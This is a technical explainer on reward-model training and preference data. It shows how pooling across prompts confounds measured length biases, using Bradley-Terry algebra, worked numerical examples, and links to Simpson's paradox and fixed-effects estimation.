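# Within-prompt and across-prompt effects in preference data and reward model errors

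## Preference data, reward models and the two kinds of variation

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that should predict how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) divides RLHF into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preference data to train a reward model, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

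Reward models are trained on human preferences because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a good poem, but most people can say which of two they like better. Training teaches the model to score responses that nobody has judged. The model also learns other features that tend to accompany the preferred responses, and length is the best-known example.

Response length varies both across prompts and within a prompt. A request for the capital of Australia calls for a sentence, while a request for an essay on the causes of the First World War calls for several pages. Two responses to the same prompt can also differ in length. One answer to the capital-city question may give only the name, and another may add a paragraph on why it isn't Sydney. People mostly use a reward model to choose between responses to the same prompt, so variation within a prompt matters more for that purpose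 than variation across prompts. Many common statistics on preference data mix the two.

### How preferences become data

Usually, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the response they prefer. Many projects also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that does not allow ties. Developers generally reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. An annotator can also rank several responses to one prompt, and a ranking of four responses gives six pairs.

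When rating, an annotator scores each response on its own, for example from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings can be turned into pairs by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, as UltraFeedback's developers did for that dataset. In mathematics, pairs can also be made without an annotator by labeling a correct answer the winner and an incorrect one the loser.

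A preference pair only gives information about the difference between two responses to one prompt. Ratings also allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, but this requires the strong assumption that annotators use the scale in the same way for a question about a capital city and a request for an essay.

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is the best-known public source of pairs. Visitors type a prompt, see anonymous responses from two randomly assigned models, and vote. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 conversations. Each row of the data is one vote and contains the two conversations, the result (one model, the other, a tie, or "both bad"), a session identifier, category tags such as mathematics or creative writing, and counts of tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) and of markdown formatting. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language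 Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) combined this release with an earlier one and kept 128,317 English-language votes. Of these, 34% went to one side, 35% went to the other, 17% were ties, and 15% were "both bad".

Every Arena prompt receives one vote, as Fradkin and colleagues note. Each record therefore holds one difference in length and one verdict. That is too little to estimate how length affects preference for that prompt, so any estimate has to use data from other prompts.

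The two responses in a comparison also don't always have the same prompt, if the prompt includes the earlier conversation. Visitors can continue a conversation after voting, and about 30% of the votes in the 2025 release come from these later rounds. After a decisive vote, both models in the next round receive the winning response as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each receives the previous response from its own side, so the next two responses continue different conversations. An analyst who wants clean comparisons within a prompt can keep only the first vote of each session.

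### From votes to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores. For responses $j$ and $k$ to prompt $i$, with scores $r_{ij}$ and $r_{ik}$:

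$$P(j \text{ beats } k \mid i) = \frac{e^{r_{ij}}}{e^{r_{ij}} + e^{r_{ik}}} = \sigma(r_{ij} - r_{ik}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so a prompt offset (an amount added to the score of every response to one prompt) doesn't change it.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number. They then look for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Lambert derives the loss by taking the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability and flipping its sign, which gives for each pair

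$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are level and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by 2. Pairs that the reward model currently misranks therefore have the most influence on training. The basic formula does not allow for ties. Fradkin and colleagues, who fit an extended version of the model to Arena votes, count a tie as half a win for each side.

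The simplest use of the finished model is best-of-n selection: sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. The language model itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning does change it. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. In the version that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe, the optimiser maximises

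$$R(x,y) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term is a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for drifting away from the starting model's distribution of responses. If the score rises with length among responses to one prompt, best-of-n selection will tend to return long responses, and reinforcement learning will tend to teach the language model to write them.

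Researchers noticed early on that outputs grow longer after RLHF, but largely attributed this to the optimiser. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues traced it to the reward models. Among eight outputs for the same input, length and reward had average correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on three datasets, although the longer response had won only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the training pairs. The paper prompted further work on the problem, and *ODIN* (2024) soon proposed a way to separate length from the rest of the reward.

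### Length and formatting as features

A feature here is any measurable property of a response. Most features measure length or formatting. *RSI Arena* (2026) follows Arena's leaderboard in counting tokens, headers, list items and bold spans. Fradkin and colleagues use thirteen features, which also cover tables, emoji, links, readability and tone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters instead of tokens, and counts the double asterisks that mark bold text.

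These choices affect the slope, which is the change in preference or reward per unit of a feature. A slope per token, for example, differs from a slope per character. Fradkin and colleagues take the logarithm of the token count, so that going from 50 to 100 tokens counts the same as going from 500 to 1,000. This is reasonable for Arena data, where responses average 800 tokens but the 10th percentile is 81 and the 90th is 1,700. That range doesn't show where the variation comes from. Some of the 81-token responses answer questions that need only a short answer, and others are one model's terse reply to a question that another model answered at length.

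Features are also correlated with each other. A long response has more room for headings and bullet points, so a slope for length estimated without controlling for formatting will include part of formatting's effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 decisive votes from the French platform Compar:IA, therefore includes formatting, length and language in one model, and finds that many of their associations with winning overlap.

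### Three slopes from the same data

Suppose the two answers to the capital-city question have 10 and 50 words and the two essays have 500 and 700. The prompt averages are then 30 and 600. Each short answer is 20 words from its prompt's average and each essay is 100 words from its own, while the two averages are 570 words apart. Measured by sums of squares, about 94% of the variation in length is across the two prompts and 6% is within them. Any collection that mixes quick questions with essay requests will show the same pattern to some degree.

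Statisticians have long worked with grouped data like this, such as patients within hospitals or pupils within schools. The definitions below follow *Fixed or Random Effects* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), with prompts in place of hospitals and responses in place of patients. Let $x_{ij}$ be the feature value of response $j$ to prompt $i$ and $r_{ij}$ its reward. Let $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{r}_i$ be the averages for prompt $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{r}$ the averages over all responses to all prompts. For simplicity, every prompt has the same number of responses.

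The **within-prompt effect** is how reward changes with the feature among responses to the same prompt. It compares each response with its own prompt's average:

$$\beta_W = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)(r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i)}{\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)^2}$$

The **across-prompt effect** is how a prompt's average reward changes with the average feature value of its responses. It ignores individual responses and compares prompts:

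$$\beta_A = \frac{\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})(\bar{r}_i - \bar{r})}{\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

The **pooled estimate** ignores which prompt each response belongs to:

$$\beta_P = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x})(r_{ij} - \bar{r})}{\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x})^2}$$

In the example, $\beta_W$ depends on whether the 50-word answer outscores the 10-word one and whether the 700-word essay outscores the 500-word one. The across-prompt effect depends on whether essays as a group outscore capital-city answers, which doesn't help someone choose between two essays.

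Human ratings can replace rewards in all three formulas. Pairwise votes need a different formula because a vote compares two responses without scoring either one. For votes, the within-prompt effect is the coefficient $\beta$ in $P(j \text{ beats } k \mid i) = \sigma(\beta(x_{ij} - x_{ik}))$, usually with added terms for other features and for the models that wrote the responses. Votes between responses to the same prompt don't provide prompt averages, so they can't be used to estimate an across-prompt effect. The within-prompt slope may also differ between prompts, in which case $\beta_W$ is an average that may not match the slope for any one prompt.

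Published figures are often pooled across prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026), for example, reports overall rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 and 0.37 for two 8-billion-parameter reward models. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, gives both a pooled and a within-prompt figure. Over 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, the global correlation between length and reward was 0.31, and the longest candidate received the highest reward for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Prompts whose responses are all long and all high-scoring could account for part of the correlation but not for the 30.8% figure, which compares only candidates for the same prompt. However, the 30.8% figure does not reflect how much longer the longest candidate was.

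### What counts as an error

People often want detail, so a link between length and reward is not always a flaw. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise, since longer outputs may be more informative. Human votes also tend to favour longer responses. *RSI Arena* quotes a length coefficient of 0.249 that Arena published in 2024, estimated from votes jointly with the other style features, and gets 0.394 from the second stage of its own voting, with a 95% interval of 0.242 to 0.559. A reward model with no length slope would fail to reproduce those votes.

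The error at issue is instead a gap between two slopes. For a kind of prompt $g$, such as short factual questions or essay requests,

$$\text{error}_g = \beta_{W,g}^{\text{reward model}} - \beta_{W,g}^{\text{human}}$$

Suppose human judges have a slope of 0.2 per hundred words on essay requests and the reward model has a slope of 0.6. The error is 0.4. If the judges have a slope of −0.4 on capital-city questions and the reward model has a slope of zero, the error is again 0.4, even though the model's scores there don't vary with length. Removing the link between length and reward can also cause harmful errors in the opposite direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of reducing the correlation between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

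The definition refers to a kind of prompt because a single prompt rarely has enough votes to estimate a human slope. Both slopes must also be in the same units. Bradley-Terry scores and the coefficients from a Bradley-Terry fit to human votes are both in log-odds, so they are comparable in principle. In practice, a reward model may be overconfident, which makes every score gap too wide. All its slopes then look too steep, even if it ranks responses exactly as people do.

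Comparing choices instead of slopes avoids the units problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 queries for each of five features, used a language model to rewrite responses to exaggerate the feature, and asked three people to judge each pair. Both versions answer the same query, so all the measured effects are within-prompt. The preference models they tested favoured the list-formatted version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. But people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of list pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features.

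On flattery, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the more agreeable response about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on a substantial share of individual pairs. Overall rates can match despite such disagreements, because too strong a preference on some prompts can offset too weak a preference on others. With 100 short queries per feature, the experiment is too small to show which prompts have which error.

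## How pooling prompts changes a measured effect

The pooled slope is an exact weighted average of the within-prompt and across-prompt slopes, where each weight is the share of the feature's variation found at that level. For example, if most of the variation in length is across prompts, the pooled length slope mostly reflects differences between prompts.

### The decomposition

The difference between a response's length and the overall average length is its difference from its prompt's average plus that average's difference from the overall average.

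$$x_{ij}-\bar{x} = (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i) + (\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})$$

Its rating or reward $r_{ij}$ splits in the same way. The numerator of the pooled slope multiplies the length distance by the reward distance and adds up the products over all responses. Multiplying out the parts gives four sums. Two of them pair a within-prompt distance with an across-prompt distance, and both come to zero, because distances from a prompt's own average cancel out within that prompt. A within-prompt sum and an across-prompt sum remain. The denominator likewise splits into

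$$S_W = \sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i)^2, \qquad S_A = m\sum_i (\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})^2$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt. By the definitions of the two slopes, the parts of the numerator equal $\beta_W S_W$ and $\beta_A S_A$, so

$$\beta_P = \frac{\beta_W S_W + \beta_A S_A}{S_W + S_A} = (1-w)\,\beta_W + w\,\beta_A, \qquad w = \frac{S_A}{S_W+S_A}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the feature's total variation that lies across prompts. It was 94% for the capital-city answers and essays. The proof uses only algebra, so the formula holds for any set of ratings or rewards. It also holds when prompts have different numbers of responses, as long as each prompt's average is weighted by its number of responses.

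In *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, Webster (2007) derives the same formula for epidemiology, where the groups are populations and the feature is exposure to something harmful. In one example, exposure raises the risk of disease by 20 percentage points in each of two groups. The slope through the two group averages is 220 points, which is impossible for a risk. But only 4% of the variation in exposure lies between the groups, so pooling raises the estimate only from 20 to 28 points. In prompt collections that mix tasks, nearly all the variation in a feature can lie between prompts.

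### Six responses to three prompts

In the following data, three prompts have two responses each. The last column subtracts 0.006 points per word from the rating.

| Prompt | Words | Rating | Rating after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 4.4 |
| A | 200 | 4 | 2.8 |
| B | 400 | 7 | 4.6 |
| B | 500 | 6 | 3.0 |
| C | 700 | 9 | 4.8 |
| C | 800 | 8 | 3.2 |

For every prompt, the response that is 100 words longer is rated 1 point lower, so $\beta_W = -0.010$ per word. The prompt averages are 150 words and 4.5 points, 450 words and 6.5 points, and 750 words and 8.5 points. Across prompts, the average rating rises by 2 points per 300 words, so $\beta_A = +0.0067$ per word.

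Each response is 50 words from its prompt's average, which gives $S_W = 6 \times 50^2 = 15{,}000$. The averages for A and C are 300 words from the overall average of 450, and B's average equals it, which gives $S_A = 4 \times 300^2 = 360{,}000$. The across-prompt share is therefore 360,000 out of 375,000, or 96%, and

$$\beta_P = 0.96 \times 0.0067 + 0.04 \times (-0.010) = +0.006$$

The pooled correlation is +0.88 and the within-prompt correlation is −1. A scatter plot of the six points would look like strong evidence that raters like long responses, although they rated the shorter response higher for every prompt. *Multilevel Modeling for Psychologists* (2012) illustrates the same point with three groups of five observations.

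Now suppose the six ratings are a reward model's scores, and a developer who takes the pooled slope for a length bias subtracts 0.006 points per word. The pooled slope becomes exactly zero, so the correction appears to have worked. But the gap between the shorter and the longer response to each prompt has grown from 1 point to 1.6, and the within-prompt slope has worsened from −0.010 to −0.016. If people were indifferent to length, the right correction would have been to add 0.010 points per word. In general, subtracting the pooled slope leaves a within-prompt slope of

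$$\beta_W - \beta_P = -w(\beta_A - \beta_W)$$

This is zero only if the two slopes are equal or the feature's average doesn't vary across prompts.

The correction happens to leave the rankings in the table unchanged. But if one response scored 0.5 points higher than another and was 100 words longer, the correction would lower its score by 0.6 points relative to the other. Best-of-n selection would then return the worse response.

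### How much of the variation lies across prompts

The share $w$ depends on the prompts and responses in the dataset. If the prompt averages in the example were 75 words apart instead of 300, with both slopes unchanged, $w$ would fall to 60% and the pooled slope would be zero. If the averages were even closer, the pooled slope would be negative. Two teams could therefore test the same reward model and report length biases of opposite sign if one sampled a mix of chat prompts and the other only essay requests.

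Having few responses per prompt inflates $w$. Suppose response lengths varied at random around the same average for every prompt. With two responses per prompt, the average lengths measured for each prompt would still differ by chance, and $w$ would be near 50%. With $m$ responses per prompt, it would be near $1/m$. A share of 50% in paired data is therefore no evidence that prompts affect length. The intraclass correlation, a related measure of how strongly values cluster by group, accounts for this chance variation and is 95% in the six-response example.

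*Within- and between-group regression for improving the robustness of causal claims* (Genser, Teles and colleagues, 2015) uses the intraclass correlation as the weight and suggests that the overall slope will be very close to the across-group slope when the correlation exceeds 0.7. Whether it is that close depends on how far apart the two slopes are. With the slopes from the example, a weight of 0.7 gives a pooled slope of +0.0017, a quarter of the across-prompt slope.

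The within-prompt slope is a weighted average of the slopes in each group. Webster shows that each group's weight is proportional to its size and the variance of the feature within it. In the data with capital-city answers and essays, the essays carry 96% of the weight in $\beta_W$. A within-prompt slope per word can therefore reflect short answers very little, even when half the prompts ask for them.

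Published figures often omit $w$. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots reward against length for 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned language model, and interprets the strong correlation as the reward model's tendency to score longer text higher. If the outputs answer a mix of prompts, a reward model with no within-prompt length slope could produce a similar plot. *One Bias After Another* judges a length correction by the overall correlation, which rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for one reward model on data unlike those used to fit the correction. That increase doesn't show whether the within-prompt slope also rose. *PIKA* also compares chosen with rejected responses, and finds that the chosen ones were 7.5% longer on average. This comparison avoids the problem if every prompt supplies one of each.

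Pooling can also hide a relationship. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found a rank correlation of only +0.178 between length and sycophancy score over 1,200 responses. The correlation was +0.548 for prompts that apply pressure from authority, +0.510 for unethical proposals and −0.163 for prompts in which the user seeks ego validation. In that last category, the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. Each of these figures still pools different prompts within a category.

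### Why the two slopes differ

Suppose that length has the same slope $b$ for every prompt, but that each prompt has its own baseline $q_i$, the rating at which its line would meet zero words. Webster calls the resulting bias confounding by group, and shows that

$$\beta_A = b + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(q_i, \bar{x}_i)}{\mathrm{var}(\bar{x}_i)}$$

The second term is the slope of the baselines on average length. In the six-response example, the baselines are 6, 11 and 16, so they rise by 5 points per 300 words, or 0.0167 per word. Adding this to the within-prompt slope of −0.010 gives the across-prompt slope of +0.0067. The within-prompt and across-prompt slopes therefore differ whenever prompts with longer responses have higher or lower baselines.

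Difficulty could produce such a pattern. Responses to hard mathematics problems tend to be long and are more likely to be wrong, which pushes the across-prompt slope down. Task type could push it either way, since raters may hold a short factual answer and a story to different standards. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users sometimes explicitly ask for longer and more detailed responses. Such a request lengthens all the responses to that prompt, but if two responses both meet it, the longer one isn't necessarily better. Prompt writers also differ, and someone who writes detailed prompts may get longer responses and may also rate more generously or more harshly than others.

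Some evidence suggests that average ratings vary with the prompt. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) relates properties of prompts to the average score of their responses. In UltraFeedback, prompts with a higher proportion of distinct words had higher average scores, with a rank correlation of +0.257. The correlation was also positive in HelpSteer2, which has human ratings. All the responses to a prompt share that prompt's wording, so this correlation is entirely across prompts. Short prompts have proportionally more distinct words, and prompt length explains most of the visible difference, so the correlation doesn't show that varied wording improves responses. The survey also lists task difficulty, the capability of the responding models and the judges' preferences as possible influences.

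The within-prompt and across-prompt slopes can differ even if the same curve relates length to reward for every prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that one reward model's scores level off beyond roughly 100 tokens. If reward were the natural logarithm of the number of words for every prompt, the data with capital-city answers and essays would give a within-prompt slope of 0.0032 per word and an across-prompt slope of 0.0057. The within-prompt slope is smaller because it is determined mostly by the essays, which lie on the flatter part of the curve, while the across-prompt slope also spans the steeper part. If the feature is the logarithm of length instead, both slopes are 1.

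### Robinson's correlations and Simpson's paradox

Two papers from the early 1950s are usually cited for results that change with the level of analysis. The first, sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), uses the 1930 US census. Foreign-born people were more often illiterate than native-born people, with a correlation of +0.118 across individuals. But the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across the nine census divisions. Immigrants must have lived disproportionately in places where illiteracy was low for other reasons. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was +0.203 across individuals, +0.773 across states and +0.946 across divisions. Inferring how individuals behave from group averages like these is now known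 as the ecological fallacy.

Robinson also gives a formula that links the correlations at the different levels. Rearranged to put the pooled correlation $\rho_P$ on the left, it is

$$\rho_P = \eta_x\eta_r\,\rho_A + \sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_r^2}\;\rho_W$$

Here $\rho_A$ and $\rho_W$ are the across-prompt and within-prompt correlations, $\eta_x^2$ is the same share as $w$, and $\eta_r^2$ is the corresponding share for ratings. In the six-response example the shares are 96% and 91%, which gives 0.937 × 1 + 0.059 × (−1) = 0.88. Unlike the weights on slopes, the weights on correlations don't sum to 1, and they depend on the ratings as well as the feature.

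Robinson criticised researchers who had only area averages, and he treated the pooled correlation across individuals as correct. Analysts of reward models have the individual responses, and for them the pooled correlation is misleading. If they made the same comparison Robinson made for the census, the across-prompt correlation of +1 in the example against the pooled +0.88, it would reveal little of the problem.

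Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, compares the pooled result with the result inside each group. In Simpson's made-up data on 52 patients, 8 of 13 treated men survive (62%) and 4 of 7 untreated men (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients survive (44%) and 2 of 5 untreated patients (40%). Treated patients survive more often among both men and women, yet overall half of the treated and half of the untreated patients survive. This happens because men survive more often than women and make up a larger share of the untreated patients than of the treated ones.

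The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses the name for any association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. In Simpson's own example, the association disappears but does not reverse. A reversal requires the grouping to be related to both variables, so when the groups are prompts, average length and average rating must both vary across them. *Simpson's paradox visualized* makes a similar point about 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. The relation between treatment and heart attacks can have opposite directions within and between trials only if the proportion of patients on the drug varies substantially across trials, as it did in these.

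The six-response example is a strict case of Simpson's paradox, because the slope is negative for every prompt but positive overall. Real preference data will rarely be so uniform, since raters may favour the longer response to some prompts and the shorter response to others. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) cites a simulation in which only 1.67% of random tables showed a full reversal. But a pooled slope can be badly wrong without changing sign. The paper also describes a closer parallel to prompts, in which people who respond faster tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying.

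Simpson's main point was that the numbers alone are not enough to decide which result to use. The same counts could describe a 52-card pack that a baby has played with, with dirty and clean cards in place of men and women. Both groups then show an association between a card's colour and whether it is a court card (a king, queen or knave), but the sensible result to use is the one from the combined table, which shows no association. For reward models, which are mainly used to rank responses to the same prompt, the sensible result is the within-prompt slope.

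The weighted average applies to slopes for ratings and rewards, but not exactly to the log-odds coefficients estimated from votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that if all groups have the same ratio of treated to untreated people, the pooled difference in success rates stays within the range of the groups' differences. The pooled log-odds ratio can still fall outside the range of the groups' log-odds ratios.

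### When the across-prompt effect is informative

*Within, Between, and Contextual Effects*, a set of course notes, uses data on pupils' mathematics scores and socioeconomic status. Pupils one unit higher in status than others at the same school score 2.19 points higher, while schools one unit higher in average status score 5.86 points higher. A model that assumes a single slope for both levels gives 2.39, which is neither the within-school nor the between-school slope. Adding the school averages to the regression separates the two. Someone studying differences between schools needs the between-school slope. Similarly, a developer who discards prompts whose responses score below some threshold needs to know the across-prompt slope, because it affects which prompts are kept.

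A group's average can also have an effect of its own, which Genser and colleagues call a context effect. Their example is a school class whose average IQ influences how well each pupil learns. Likewise, a rater who sees several responses side by side may judge a 300-word response differently if the others have 100 words each rather than 800. The average length of the responses would then affect ratings directly.

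Comparisons within groups are not always closer to the causal effect either, and *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* questions the belief that they are. Genser and colleagues studied 25,817 adults in six water districts polluted with the industrial chemical PFOA. People with more PFOA in their blood had higher lymphocyte counts than others in the same district, but districts with higher average PFOA did not have higher average counts. They suspected that the pattern within districts came from individual differences, such as in metabolism, which would have little effect on district averages. With only six districts, though, other differences between the districts could have hidden a real effect.

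Comparisons between responses to one prompt can have the same problem. If stronger models write longer responses, the within-prompt slope for length partly measures the models' quality. A developer could randomly assign each prompt a target length, such as 100 or 300 words, and have the same models write all the responses to that length without telling the raters the target. Average length would then be unrelated to the prompt's difficulty, task or author except by chance, and the across-prompt slope would estimate the effect of length itself.

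Without random assignment, the across-prompt slope may only reflect the mix of prompts, so adding a thousand questions about capital cities to the dataset could change it. An analyst can check for this by comparing prompts of a single type, such as essay requests. If the slope disappears, it came from differences between types of task. Even if it remains, length may not be the cause, because harder essay topics could lead to essays that are both longer and worse.

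## What pairwise training removes and what it leaves

In the six-response example, the pooled slope was positive only because the prompts with longer responses also had higher baselines. A reward model trained on ratings can learn the same wrong slope, but training on pairs can't produce it because the Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt. However, a model trained on pairs can end up applying one average slope to all prompts, even if people want more length for some and less for others.

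### Prompt offsets cancel

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. A prompt offset $c(x)$ cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's:

$$[r(x,y_j)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_k)+c(x)] = r(x,y_j)-r(x,y_k)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss therefore doesn't change either. The offset can be higher for mathematics than for poetry, or even a different random number for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and points out that the zero level of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. More votes of the same kind would not help, because comparisons identify the true reward only up to a per-prompt shift, as *Reward Bias Substitution* notes.

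The same subtraction removes the prompt baselines $q_i$, which cause confounding by group, and leaves only $b(x_{ij}-x_{ik})$. In the six-response example, the shorter response wins all three pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model with length as its only feature has a negative slope, unlike the pooled regression. Because there are no exceptions, the three pairs can't determine the size of the slope, but they give the right sign.

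Comparing two responses also cancels a rater's overall generosity or harshness. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that annotators judge each response by its true utility plus a personal bias. A bias that adds the same amount to both responses doesn't affect the choice. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution.

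All of this holds only when both responses answer the same prompt. Later rounds of Arena conversations can break this condition, leaving two different offsets in the comparison. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts because their analysis finds no inherent advantage in using the same prompt. Such comparisons would provide information about the offsets but would also bring the across-prompt effect back into the training data.

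Because the loss doesn't determine the offsets, a pooled statistic on a trained model's scores can be badly misleading. If the six ratings were scores from a reward model, subtracting 4 from both scores for prompt B and 8 from both scores for prompt C would leave the Bradley-Terry loss and all the rankings within prompts unchanged, but the pooled slope would go from +0.006 to −0.0068 per word. *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges this problem in its own measure of how strongly a reward depends on a feature, and gives a version that prompt offsets don't affect.

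Offsets in real reward models are large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated that 34% to 64% of the variation in six models' scores on HelpSteer2 was between prompts, while the human ratings in that public dataset had no measurable variation between prompts. These offsets affect comparisons of scores across prompts but not best-of-n selection.

### The link to fixed effects

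The Bradley-Terry likelihood also follows from a standard method for grouped data. Suppose a rater labels every response good or bad, and the chance of a good label for response $j$ to prompt $i$ is

$$P(j \text{ good}) = \sigma(\alpha_i + r_{ij})$$

The prompt offset $\alpha_i$ is high if the prompt is easy or the rater lenient. If the two labels are independent given the offset and the scores, the probability that $j$ gets a good label and $k$ a bad one is

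$$\frac{e^{\alpha_i+r_{ij}}}{(1+e^{\alpha_i+r_{ij}})(1+e^{\alpha_i+r_{ik}})}$$

The probability of the opposite result has the same denominator, with $e^{\alpha_i+r_{ik}}$ on top. Now keep only the prompts where exactly one response is good. The denominators cancel, and then so does the offset:

$$P(j \text{ good} \mid \text{exactly one good}) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i+r_{ij}}}{e^{\alpha_i+r_{ij}}+e^{\alpha_i+r_{ik}}} = \sigma(r_{ij}-r_{ik})$$

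This is the Bradley-Terry probability. Econometricians call the method Chamberlain's conditional logit and use it to estimate slopes from yes-or-no outcomes when every group has its own fixed effect. In educational testing, the starting formula is the Rasch model, which gives the chance that a candidate passes a test. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes the derivation for two candidates who take the same test, where the test's difficulty corresponds to the prompt offset. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) turns the result into an estimation method that randomly pairs test items and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the resulting comparisons.

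When exactly one of two responses gets a good label, the prompt's offset has no effect on which one it is. Suppose the responses have scores of 1 and 0. If the prompt has an offset of 2, the better response gets a good label 95% of the time and the worse one 88% of the time. With an offset of −2, the figures are 27% and 12%. But among cases with exactly one good label, the better response has it 73% of the time for both prompts. Such cases arise 16% of the time for the first prompt and 32% for the second. The conditional likelihood uses only these cases.

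Numerical ratings behave in the same way. With two rated responses per prompt, the within-prompt slope defined earlier reduces to

$$\beta_W = \frac{\sum_i (x_{ij}-x_{ik})(r_{ij}-r_{ik})}{\sum_i (x_{ij}-x_{ik})^2}$$

which is a regression of the rating gap on the length gap. An analyst who fits a Bradley-Terry model with length as a feature is therefore already doing fixed-effects estimation, and there is no further prompt offset to take out.

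The equivalence is between likelihoods and doesn't describe how people vote, because real votes don't come from pairs of good and bad labels. It also requires the offset to be additive on the log-odds scale. Some prompts may instead make raters more sensitive to length or reverse the direction of their preference, and subtraction doesn't remove these differences in slope.

### One slope for prompts that differ

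Let each prompt have its own slope $b_i$. The baseline still cancels, but the log-odds that the longer response wins are now $b_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the length gap between the two responses. A model with a single slope $\beta$ has to compromise. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood settles on the value that satisfies

$$\sum_i d_i\,[\sigma(b_i d_i)-\sigma(\beta d_i)] = 0$$

The solution is roughly an average of the individual slopes, with each prompt weighted by $d_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the longer response wins. The squared gap $d_i^2$ is the pairwise version of the weighting that Webster derived for ordinary slopes. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest when the two responses are equally likely to win and shrinks as the result becomes more certain, which partly offsets the influence of large gaps.

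Suppose half the prompts ask for essays and half are short factual questions. The slope of people's preferences on length, per hundred words, is +1 for essays and −0.5 for factual answers. Two essays typically differ by 200 words and two factual answers by 50. The best single slope is then about 0.83.

| Prompts | Human slope | Length gap | Longer response wins | Prediction with slope 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
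| Essay requests | +1 | 2 | 88% | 84% |
| Factual questions | −0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 60% |

The model's slope is 0.17 too low for essays and 1.33 too high for factual questions. It ranks the longer answer first for every factual question, so it agrees with people 44% of the time, compared with 56% for a model with the right slope. For these questions, best-of-n selection would return the longest answer, which people like least on average. Accuracy over all prompts is 66% out of a possible 72%, and a developer who looked only at the overall figure could easily attribute the shortfall to noisy votes.

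The fitted slope is close to the slope for essays because essays carry about 89% of the weight, even though they supply half the pairs. A plain average of the two human slopes would be 0.25. Collecting a million more pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.83 more precise.

Changing the responses, however, would change the best single slope. If two factual answers also differed by 200 words, the slope would fall to 0.15, even with the same people, prompts and preferences. Developers therefore influence which prompts determine the slope when they choose which responses to pair. If they deliberately pair very different responses, the prompts that have such responses affect the slope most.

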